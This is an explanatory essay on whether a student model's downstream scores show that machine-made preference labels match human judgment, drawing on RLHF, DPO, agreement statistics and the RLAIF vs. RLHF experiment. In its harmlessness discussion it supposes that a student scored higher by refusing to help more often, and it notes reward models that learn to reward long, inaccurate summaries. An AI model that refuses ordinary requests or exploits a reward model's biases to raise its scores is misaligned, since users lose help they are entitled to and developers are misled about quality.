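# Transfer performance as evidence that machine-generated supervision tracks human judgment

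## Machine-made labels and two ways of checking them

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or safe, so developers train it further on *labels*, which are judgments about which answers are better than others. People used to write nearly all of these labels, but language models now write many of them. *Machine-made labels* are the preferences, scores and explanations that a model produces in place of human ones. The *labeller* is the person or model that produces a label, and the *student* is the model that trains on the labels, directly or through an intermediate model.

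Developers check machine-made labels by comparing them with human labels on the same items, or by training a student model on them and measuring how well it does. How much the two checks differ depends on what happens to a label after it is written and before the student finishes training.

### Training on human preferences

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it at OpenAI to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and later studies have reused their procedure and data. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they took a model that could already write fluent text and trained it further to write summaries like the posters' own. Preference training starts from the resulting model, called the *SFT baseline*, and evaluators later compare the finished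 student with it.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of summaries that is easy to follow through the whole process. The post's writer met a girlfriend online about six months earlier. She hasn't started college yet, and the writer fears she will meet other people and fall in love with one of them. Summary 1 describes an amazing relationship and an insecurity that comes from a "lack of college graduation" and worry about other people finding her. Summary 2 says the writer feels insecure because she hasn't started college and might fall for someone else, and it ends with the question of whether this is ridiculous.

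A human labeller reads a post and two summaries of it, then picks one summary. The preference label used for training records only that choice, not the reason for it. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 such comparisons.

The next step turns the comparisons into a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the SFT baseline by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. Training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

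P(Summary 2 beats Summary 1) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two summaries, and σ converts their difference into a probability. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If the reward model currently gives Summary 1 a score of 0.2 and Summary 2 a score of 1.0 (invented numbers), the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a person picks Summary 2 is 0.69. The person did pick it, so training adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability by widening the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field for statisticians, points out that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

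The advantage of a reward model is that it can score summaries that no person has read. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model in training (the *policy*) writes new summaries, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R = r(post, summary) − β · log [π(summary | post) / π_SFT(summary | post)]

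The fraction compares how likely the summary is under the current policy, π, with how likely it is under the SFT baseline. The penalty grows, on average, as the policy drifts further from that baseline, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited range of summaries, and its scores are less trustworthy outside that range. When Stiennon and colleagues let the policy drift very far, the scores eventually ran opposite to what people preferred.

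By this point, the only trace of the girlfriend pair is a slight shift in the reward model's weights, mixed in with the effects of tens of thousands of other pairs. That shift affects the policy only through the scores given to summaries the policy itself generated.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, drops the separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same objective. If a policy maximises reward minus the drift penalty, the reward of a summary equals β times the logarithm of that same fraction, π over π_SFT, plus a term that depends only on the post. This term is identical for both summaries of a post, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The resulting formula for the probability of a choice contains only the policy, the SFT baseline and β, so developers can fit the policy directly to the preference labels.

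On the girlfriend pair, DPO raises the policy's probability of writing Summary 2, relative to the baseline, and lowers its probability of writing Summary 1. If the policy becomes twice as likely as the baseline to write Summary 2 and half as likely to write Summary 1, the implied difference in reward is β · log 4. DPO needs no new summaries and no reinforcement learning, so it is much simpler to run.

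### Where a model replaces the person

The labeller in this method does not have to be human. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the company Anthropic used a language model instead, and called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Their "constitution" was a list of sixteen short written principles. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to provocative prompts in light of these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. Later work took up the second stage, in which a language model received a conversation, one principle drawn at random, and two possible replies marked (A) and (B). The prompt ended just before the answer, and the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words to label the pair.

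Bai and colleagues replaced human labels with machine-made ones only for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on 182,831 machine-made comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert recounts that AI feedback has since become the default, after some early debate over whether it worked, and that Anthropic's own method has changed substantially.

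Lee and colleagues replaced all the human labels with labels from a large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. They gave it the post, the two summaries and a definition of a good summary in terms of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then asked it to explain which summary was better. They added that explanation to a second prompt, asked for a verdict of "1" or "2", and again took the probabilities of the two tokens. They ran each pair twice, with the summaries in opposite order, and averaged the results because the order alone can sway the verdict. On summaries, their large labeller favoured the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. If the two runs on the girlfriend pair gave Summary 2 probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 (invented numbers again), the label would be 0.65. The reward model then trains toward 0.65 instead of a flat "Summary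 2 wins", and the rest of the pipeline runs as before.

The labeller's explanation for this pair favours Summary 2. It also faults Summary 1 for saying that the girlfriend has graduated from college, but Lee and colleagues note that Summary 1 does not say this. The preference may well match a person's even though part of the reasoning is wrong. The reward model receives only the two probabilities, not the reasoning.

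A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares answers, for training or evaluation. A judge can also replace the reward model. In a variant that Lee and colleagues introduced, the judge rates each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. More recent systems give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Its criteria include that the answer contains exactly five artefacts and that it uses language that stimulates curiosity. A judge can check the first by counting, but the second requires the kind of judgment that developers used to pay people for.

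Researchers in interpretability, who study what goes on inside a network, also use models as labellers. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a given neuron, one of the network's small computing units, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, such as "references to legal contracts". A person could write the same phrase, but a large network has far too many neurons for people to work through. Usually no student trains on these explanations. Researchers check them by scoring how well a model can use them to predict the neuron's activity, much as they check preference labels by a student's results.

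### The direct check and the indirect check

The direct check compares machine-made and human labels for the same items. It usually produces an *agreement rate*, the share of items on which the two labels match. Lee and colleagues first round the machine-made label to a plain choice, so that 0.65 for Summary 2 becomes "Summary 2". Each pair of summaries scores 1 if the human labeller chose the same summary and 0 otherwise, and the average over all pairs is the agreement rate. Bai and colleagues ran a similar test before they trained anything on AI feedback. They gave models 438 pairs of replies, after the researchers had settled which reply in each pair was better, and counted how often the models picked the better one.

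This check tests the labels themselves. If the human labeller chose Summary 1 of the girlfriend pair, the disagreement appears in the result, and a researcher can go back to the pair to look for the cause.

The indirect check trains a student model on the labels and then measures its performance. This measurement, called a *downstream score*, may be a benchmark result or a *win rate*, which is how often evaluators prefer one model's answer to another's. Lee and colleagues showed human evaluators posts not used in training, with summaries from several policies, and asked them to rank the summaries without ties. From the rankings they computed how often each policy beat the SFT baseline, where 50% meant the two were level. The student trained on machine-made labels did about as well as the one trained on human labels. For harmlessness, they had evaluators rate each reply separately, because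 many pairs of replies were equally safe and a ranking would have meant little. Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare their finished models in conversation.

In this second procedure, evaluators see new summaries of new posts, written by a model other than the labeller. They don't go back to the girlfriend pair, so anything they conclude about the labels is an inference.

The indirect check is popular anyway, partly because of cost. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a preference label for a pair of summaries cost $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from a machine. At those rates, 64,832 comparisons would cost about $43,000 with human labels and just under $4,000 with machine-made ones. The gap has since widened. Lambert's figures for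 2026 are $1 to more than $10 for a human label and less than a cent for a machine-made one. A team that chose machine-made labels to avoid this expense will be reluctant to buy human labels just to check them, and in a new domain there may be no existing human labels to compare with.

The argument from cost is weaker than it looks, though, because a direct check needs only a sample. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task from existing datasets, but evaluating their trained policies took around 18,000 new human ratings. The indirect check saves money mainly when the evaluation uses a benchmark or a judge, or when the team was going to evaluate the student anyway.

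That last case is the common one, and it suggests what is probably the better reason. Developers want a good model, and labels are a means to it. Lee and colleagues take this view of reward models, whose usefulness they think should be judged by running the reinforcement learning and having people evaluate the resulting policy. This is sensible for a developer choosing between two sets of labels. If the student is good enough, it can seem not to matter in practice whether its labels matched human judgment.

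Agreement with human judgment matters more when the labels will be used beyond training one student, for example to train a different model or to replace human opinion in an evaluation. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while machine-made preference data has little noise but a lot of bias, and can have side effects on the student that are hard to foresee. Lambert also observes that academic studies find the two kinds of data comparable, yet the leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Much of the academic evidence comes from measuring how well trained students score, which raises the question of when, if ever, a student's good downstream score is a reason to believe that the labels it was trained on agree with human judgment.

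## What it means for labels to agree with human judgment

If a person and a language model both pick Summary 2 of the girlfriend pair, they agree on which summary is better, but they may disagree about how much better it is or why, and both may be wrong. Over thousands of pairs, they could match on most items only because one answer is far more common than the other. They could also match on fairly few items and still rank the same systems best. A student's good downstream score may be evidence of one of these kinds of agreement but not another.

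### Agreement on single items

The simplest measure of agreement is the agreement rate, which an early validation of model judges relied on. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and had six models answer them. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, judged the same pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

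With ties excluded, GPT-4 matched a human vote 85% of the time on the first turn, and two people matched each other 81% of the time. With ties as a third possible answer, those figures drop to 66% and 63%. The drop is large because the 85% comes from 859 of 1,343 comparisons. In the rest, the person or GPT-4 declared a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

The agreement rate also depends on the pairs chosen. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the two models were close in quality, and nearly always when one was far better. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been fine-tuned, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. Pairs for preference training often come from a single model or closely related models, so they probably resemble the pairs that were close in quality.

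### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who answer at random will still match on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate, and pₑ is the rate expected if the labellers each used every label as often as they actually did but answered independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

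In an invented example, a person and a model label the same 100 replies, and each calls 90 safe and 10 unsafe. They agree on 84 safe replies and 4 unsafe ones, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.88. By chance, both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. On preference pairs where each position wins half the time, pₑ is 0.5, so an agreement rate of only 65% gives a kappa of 0.30, close to the kappa for 88% agreement on the safety labels.

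Real data can be more lopsided than this. In SummEval, a set of summaries with expert ratings, people gave the top score of 5 for factual consistency 89% of the time, according to Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. A labeller that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would match 89% of those scores, but its kappa would be zero.

### Agreement on which system is better

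Developers often want to know which of several systems is best, and a judge that is mediocre on single items can answer that well. Imagine ten systems and a judge that matches a person's vote on 65% of items, with mistakes unrelated to anything about the item (*random error*). If people prefer a system in a share h of its comparisons, the judge prefers it in

0.65h + 0.35(1 − h) = 0.35 + 0.30h

The first term covers comparisons the system won with people and also wins with the judge. The second covers the ones it lost with people and wins by the judge's mistake. With invented human win rates, the judge's expected results are:

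| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human win rate (%) | 84 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 54 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| Judge's win rate (%) | 60.2 | 58.4 | 56.3 | 53.9 | 51.2 | 48.8 | 46.1 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

The judge ranks the systems in the same order as people do, because its random mistakes pull every system's score toward 50% by the same factor. This shrinks the gaps between systems, so detecting them takes a larger sample. The top two systems are 6 points apart with people and 1.8 points apart with the judge. Separating them by two standard errors takes roughly 340 human votes per system, or about 6,000 of the judge's verdicts.

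Now suppose the fifth system writes long answers and the judge favors long answers. This is *systematic error*, meaning mistakes that depend on a feature of the item being judged. If this bias adds 8 points to the system's win rate, the system moves from fifth place to second. Each system takes part in only a fifth of all comparisons, so the bias changes 1.6% of verdicts, and the judge's overall agreement rate stays between 63% and 67%. A judge with an agreement rate of about 65% can therefore produce either a perfect ranking or a badly wrong one.

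*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a theoretical analysis, makes the condition more precise. If a judge behaves the same way toward every system, that is enough to recover the true ranking when answers get one of two scores, such as right or wrong, but not when there are three or more possible scores. For example, suppose the scale is 0, 1 and 2, and the judge always raises a 1 to a 2. System A deserves a 1 every time. System B deserves a 2 on 60% of items and a 0 on the rest, so its true average of 1.2 is higher. The judge wrongly ranks A first, because it gives A an average of 2 and leaves B at 1.2.

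*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) summarises JuStRank, a 2025 benchmark by Gera and colleagues that scored 48 judge set-ups by how well each one's ranking of systems matched a leaderboard based on human votes. The benchmark found that a judge's quality on single verdicts can differ from its quality on rankings. Many researchers have drawn the reassuring conclusion from such work that judges get many items wrong but still put systems in the right order.

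Han and Kim preregistered that lesson as a hypothesis with thresholds, and it failed. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and had five recent models judge each one with the answers in both orders. The median kappa with the human vote was 0.22. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The nine systems form 36 pairs. The two best judges reversed 2 of them relative to the human ranking (τ = 0.89), two others reversed 6 (0.67), and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15 (0.17). The hypothesis required a median τ above 0.8, and the median was 0.67.

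Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its result, but leaving Luna out raises the median only to 0.78. Some of the disagreement was clearly systematic, since voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while two judges from the same company placed it fourth. Nine systems are too few to distinguish systematic from random error using the rankings alone, and every judge's τ fell within the range that purely random mistakes would produce.

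The low kappas also need a caveat because each comparison carried a single user's vote, and single votes are noisy. The two best judges reproduced the human preference between systems on 22 of 23 pairs with just 25 verdicts per pair, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of those pairs. A judge can therefore often differ from individual voters and still be a steadier guide to what voters prefer on average.

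### Agreement on how much better, and why

An agreement rate counts a machine-made label of 0.65 for Summary 2 the same as one of 0.95, since both round to "Summary 2". But a reward model trained on the unrounded labels needs a different score difference to fit each. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, the difference is 0.62 for a label of 0.65 and 2.94 for a label of 0.95. If 65 people in 100 would choose Summary 2, a label of 0.95 favors the same summary as most people but makes the difference in reward nearly five times too large.

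In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate course compare 720 pairs of replies and mark the better one as a little or much better. Two people made the same choice (one reply, the other, or neither) on 59% of pairs. Their weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.40. Language models then labelled the same pairs, and their labels correlated moderately with people's on which reply was better but agreed poorly on how much better it was. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller for current labellers.

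A model can also match people's choices for different reasons. Suppose people pick the more accurate of two summaries and a model picks the longer one. If the more accurate summary is also longer in 80% of pairs, the agreement rate is 80%. A model that checks the facts and errs on one pair in five has the same rate. Their agreement rates diverge once a policy starts writing its own summaries, because a reward model that has learned to prefer length will give high scores to long, inaccurate ones.

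A labeller's reasons are hard to observe, and its written explanation is weak evidence of them, as the false statement about Summary 1 in the girlfriend pair illustrates. The pairs a labeller finds hard give a further hint. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the pairs on which two people strongly disagreed with those on which two models did and found an overlap below 7%, so people and those models mostly found pairs hard for different reasons.

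### Whether a model can stand in for a person

None of these measures comes with a passing mark. An agreement rate of 70% could be excellent on a task where people themselves match 65% of the time, and poor on one where they match 95% of the time. Calderon and colleagues therefore compare the model with individual people, in a procedure they call the alternative annotator test:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
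2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they calculate how well the model's label matches the remaining people's labels, and how well the absent person's label does.
3. The model gets a point on an item if it matches the others at least as well as the absent person does. The person gets a point under the same rule, so a tie gives both a point. Dividing by the number of items gives two *advantage probabilities*, one for the model and one for the person.
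4. A t-test checks whether the model's probability exceeds the person's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The researchers repeat this for each person and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

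The allowance, ε, can determine whether a model passes. In an invented example, the model does better than the left-out annotator on 12 of 100 items, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. The advantage probabilities are then 0.82 for the model and 0.88 for the annotator. The model passes with ε at 0.2 (t = −2.6) but not with ε at 0.1 (t = −0.7). A model that passes is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more annotator, given its price, but it can be slightly worse than the person it replaces.

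Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With plain prompts, nearly all the models passed on four of the datasets, and none passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. When the prompt included worked examples, two models passed on SummEval. On MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 matched people, even the newer GPT-4o failed. This shows how much a verdict of "as good as people" depends on the method, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the test allowed ties and used only three experts and 120 items.

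In *AltRA-Test*, a successor test that covers more recent models, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that the same people label every item. They draw three human labels per item, replace one with the model's, and measure how much agreement changes using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two labellers. A model passes if they can show statistically that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 95 of 201 combinations, even with the best prompt for each. Results depended most on the task. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where replacing one of three people with the best model lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.61.

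### What an average can hide

Suppose 15% of the items in a dataset are of one difficult kind. A labeller that matches people on 95% of the ordinary items and 50% of the difficult ones still has an overall agreement rate of 88%. If each item has two possible answers, the labeller may be doing no better than chance on the difficult ones.

Omar and colleagues found a case of this in DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed the test when the human labels came from the whole pool of raters. When the researchers ran the test within each group, three failed among Latinx raters, and only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. A developer who trained a safety model on labels from one of those three would have had a valid test result for the whole pool and no warning of the failure among Latinx raters.

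An overall result can also hide poor agreement on individual criteria. On images of skin lesions, all the models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the other nine criteria.

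The problem with a single score is especially clear in machine-written explanations. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) examines descriptions of *features*, which are neurons or other small components of a network's activity. One feature was active on text about business competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these suggest something like "trade war" or "bidding war". Descriptions based on the text that activates a feature were generally better at predicting what else would activate it, while those based on the words it promotes were better at identifying its effect on the output. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points, so a researcher who ran only one test would have rated some descriptions as good that did poorly on the other.

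### Agreement and correctness

People make mistakes, and a labeller can agree with them by making the same ones. Omar and colleagues note that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with human annotators. But the test did track correctness on one set of photographs where people were mostly right. This set had both human labels and an answer key, and the average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

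A judge can also agree well with people overall but do badly on questions with a right answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 in 20.

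A labeller that disagrees with people isn't always wrong. When a voter in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's reasoning. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. In Han and Kim's study, the two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small, cheap one did. The larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though the study did not test this.

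Some benchmarks don't rely on human preference. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations in which one is worse by construction, so a judge's verdict is right or wrong regardless of which one people would choose. Many of the benchmarks that developers use to measure students also have an answer key. If a student improves at maths after training on machine-made preferences, that may be some evidence that the labels favoured correct solutions. It doesn't show that people would have chosen the same solutions, particularly if they tend to prefer a confident, well-formatted answer even when it contains a mistake.

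## The argument from transfer, and the RLAIF experiment that tests it

Researchers often take a student's results as evidence about its labels. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) summarizes Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and machine-made labels by saying that the two gave comparable quality, "validating AI feedback as a substitute". That is fair if it means that a developer can train on machine-made labels and get a student about as good. But Liu and colleagues describe the swap as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. How close those two probabilities are is a fact about the labels, and we can judge it from students' results only by a further inference, the *argument from transfer*.

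A lot can rest on this inference, because many teams new to RLHF leave out human preference data, as Lambert reports.

### The four premises

The argument goes as follows:

1. The student did well.
2. It did well because of its labels.
3. Labels that disagreed with people would have done worse.
4. The measure of "well" is itself human judgment.

If all four premises hold, the student's success is a reason to think that its labels agree with human judgment.

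A downstream score can show that the student did well, but only compared with another model. The SFT baseline is easy to beat, and a student trained on human labels is harder to beat.

Attributing a student's win over the baseline to the labels requires more evidence, because the student also differs from the baseline in other ways. For instance, reinforcement learning may have taught it to write longer answers, and evaluators may like longer answers regardless of which ones the labeller preferred.

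Most studies don't test the claim that labels that disagree with human judgment would have produced a worse student, because they never train a student on such labels. The claim also limits how strong the conclusion can be. If only random labels would have produced a worse student, the student's success shows only that its labels are better than random. Those labels could still agree with people much less often than people agree with each other.

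The evaluation must rely on human judgment, which rules out maths benchmarks and win rates from a model judge. A model judge's preferences may be closer to the AI labeller's than to people's.

### How much a good score should count

It is rarely possible to show that a premise is simply true, so it helps to ask how likely the result would have been with good labels and with poor ones. Say that good labels match people about as often as people match each other, and that poor labels match them much less often. Bayes' rule then gives

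odds of good labels after the result = odds before × P(result | good labels) / P(result | poor labels)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose that a student beats the SFT baseline with probability 0.95 if its labels are good and 0.85 if they are poor (all the probabilities here are invented). The ratio is 1.12. If the student does beat it, someone who gave the labels a 50% chance of being good should now give them 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or 53%. The student's success is almost no evidence that the labels are good, because it would usually have succeeded with poor labels too.

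A result with probability 0.8 under good labels and 0.1 under poor ones has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability that the labels are good from 50% to 89%. Good labels are less likely to produce this result than to beat the baseline, but this result is much stronger evidence that the labels are good.

Repeating an easy test doesn't help much. If a student beats the baseline with probability 0.95 or 0.85, depending on the hypothesis, five independent successes would raise a 50% prior to 64%, and published successes that share a dataset or a labeller are not independent. A single failure is more informative because it has probability 0.05 or 0.15, which would lower the same prior to 25%.

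Most objections to the argument from transfer are reasons to think that the bottom of the fraction is large, meaning that a student trained on poor labels would also be likely to do well. This could happen if the gain comes from something other than the labels, or if the evaluator has the same biases as the labeller, so that labels people would reject can still lead to a high score. Lee and colleagues tested this for summaries, alongside their main comparison, by training a student on labels already known to agree less with people.

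### The main comparison

Lee and colleagues trained students for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task they took an existing dataset of answer pairs with human labels, had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. All the students began as versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model, and went through the same reinforcement learning. So within each task, the human-labelled and machine-labelled students differ in little except the source of their labels.

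There are two small exceptions. For summaries, the two reward models started from different versions of the small model, because each did better from a different one. The researchers also chose the labelling prompt for each task by its agreement with human labels, so they knew before training any student that the labels agreed with people fairly well. That is direct evidence, which the argument from transfer is supposed not to need.

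In the evaluation, three people ranked each of about 2,000 sets of answers. Their rankings were reasonably consistent, with a Kendall's W of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings.

On summaries, people preferred the machine-labelled student to the SFT baseline 71% of the time and the human-labelled student 73% of the time. When they compared the two students directly, they split 50–50. They also preferred both students' summaries to the ones the Reddit posters had written, 79% and 80% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the win rates over the baseline were 63% and 64%, and the machine-labelled student won 52% of direct comparisons. None of these differences between the two students was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, the machine-labelled student did clearly better. Evaluators rated 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled student and 64%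 for the baseline.

This is good support for two of the premises, that the students did well and that people judged them. But a language model helped decide which students the evaluators saw. For each training run, Lee and colleagues took four saved versions of the student with high rewards, used an off-the-shelf model to compare their answers with the baseline's, read about a dozen examples themselves, and kept the version that looked best. They selected the human-labelled students in the same way, so this probably didn't bias the comparison much, but it means that none of the students was chosen independently of a model's judgment.

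The case for crediting the labels is weaker, mainly because of summary length. The summaries shown to evaluators averaged 164 characters for the student trained on machine labels, 161 for the one trained on human labels and 132 for the baseline. People often mistake a longer summary for a better one. Lee and colleagues corrected for this afterwards by fitting a logistic regression that uses the ratio of a summary's length to its rival's to predict whether it wins. They then took its prediction at a ratio of 1, meaning equal lengths.

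The length correction lowers the win rates over the baseline from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, so more than half of the lead over an even split is associated with length. That part of the gain is not necessarily spurious, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and the labels may have favoured longer summaries for that reason. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has captured how length affects people's choices. The correction hardly changes the results on helpful dialogue (61% for both students), and it slightly widens the gap on harmlessness, to 91% against 78%.

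Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out because neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement over the baseline after correcting for length. The three reported tasks are therefore tasks where preference training is known to work, which makes beating the baseline a little less surprising.

### Equal students from unequal labels

It would be natural to conclude from the level results that the two sets of labels were about equally good. Lee and colleagues' own direct measurements count against that. They tested each reward model on human preferences that they had kept out of training, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred:

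| Task | Accuracy of reward model, human labels | Accuracy of reward model, machine-made labels | Student's result, human labels | Student's result, machine-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% win rate | 71% win rate |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% win rate | 63% win rate |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% harmless | 88% harmless |

On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on machine-made labels agreed with people 8 points less often than the one trained on human labels, but the students' results differed by only one point. Lee and colleagues note that some gap between the reward models is expected, because the human-labelled one had learned from the same kind of human data as the test used. Still, agreement with those human preferences is what is in question, and the difference in agreement did not show in the students' results.

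Harmlessness is the most awkward case for the argument. The student trained on machine-made labels scored 12 points higher than the one trained on human labels, which could not happen if a student's score tracked its labels' agreement with human labels. Perhaps the model applied the idea of harm more consistently than the people who labelled the data. It may also matter that those people chose the safer of two replies, while the evaluators judged single replies as harmful or harmless. A reply that refuses to help counts as harmless, so a student that refused more often could have scored higher without being better overall. If any of these explanations is right, the high score is not evidence that the machine-made labels closely matched the human ones.

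Two students may win equally often for different reasons. Lee and colleagues noticed in the summaries that the student trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's writer, while the student trained on machine labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that was not in the post. A blind rating of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference, but a sample that small could only have revealed a large difference.

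They also trained a reward model on both sets of labels. Its student beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, and won 48% of direct comparisons with the human-labelled student. The difference isn't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the machine-made labels helped or hurt.

### A labeller that agreed with people less often

Changing the labeller tests whether worse labels make a worse student. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with human labels on 78.0% of pairs and PaLM 2 Extra-Small on 62.7%. If the first and second summaries each win half the time, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.56 and 0.25. Both rates probably overstate agreement on the reward models' training data, because Lee and colleagues measured them only on pairs where the human labeller had expressed high confidence, while the reward models also trained on harder pairs.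 For the same reason, the 78.0% isn't directly comparable to the 73–77% agreement between people that Lee and colleagues cite for this dataset.

The difference between the labellers carried over to the reward models. The reward model trained on the small labeller's preferences matched people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the large labeller's. But the difference had nearly disappeared when people judged the students. The small labeller's student beat the baseline 68% of the time and the large labeller's 71% (p = 0.07). After correcting for length, both win rates are 59%.

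A p-value of 0.07 doesn't establish that the students were equal. For a gap of 3 points, it implies a standard error of about 1.7, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to 6 points. But students trained on either set of labels beat the baseline comfortably, so that result alone barely helps distinguish labels at 78.0% from labels at 62.7% (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Labels that are often wrong can still push a student in the right direction on average. The experiment doesn't show how a student would do on labels that carry no human preference at all, since even 62.7% is well above chance.

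Lee and colleagues evaluated the large labeller's standard labels a second time, in an experiment on prompts, which gives an idea of how much these win rates vary for reasons unrelated to the labels. The student's win rate over the baseline was 71% in the first evaluation and 67% in the second, while the length-corrected figure was 59% in the first and 63% in the second. The second evaluation may have used a newly trained student or new ratings of the same one, but either way the same labelling method gave results 4 points apart, which is more than the 3-point difference between the large labeller and the small one.

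How the labeller was used made a bigger difference than its agreement rate. In the variant that replaces the reward model with a judge, the small labeller's student beat the baseline 74% of the time, level with the student trained on human labels. In direct comparisons, people preferred the small labeller's student from this variant to its student trained with a reward model 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the labeller in this variant was the model the student started from, and the student won 66% of the time, slightly more than with human labels. The small labeller's 62.7% agreement rate is for choices between pairs, and its scores for single summaries may agree with people better than that. Even so, inferring its pairwise agreement from its students' performance would give two quite different answers, depending on which student was used.

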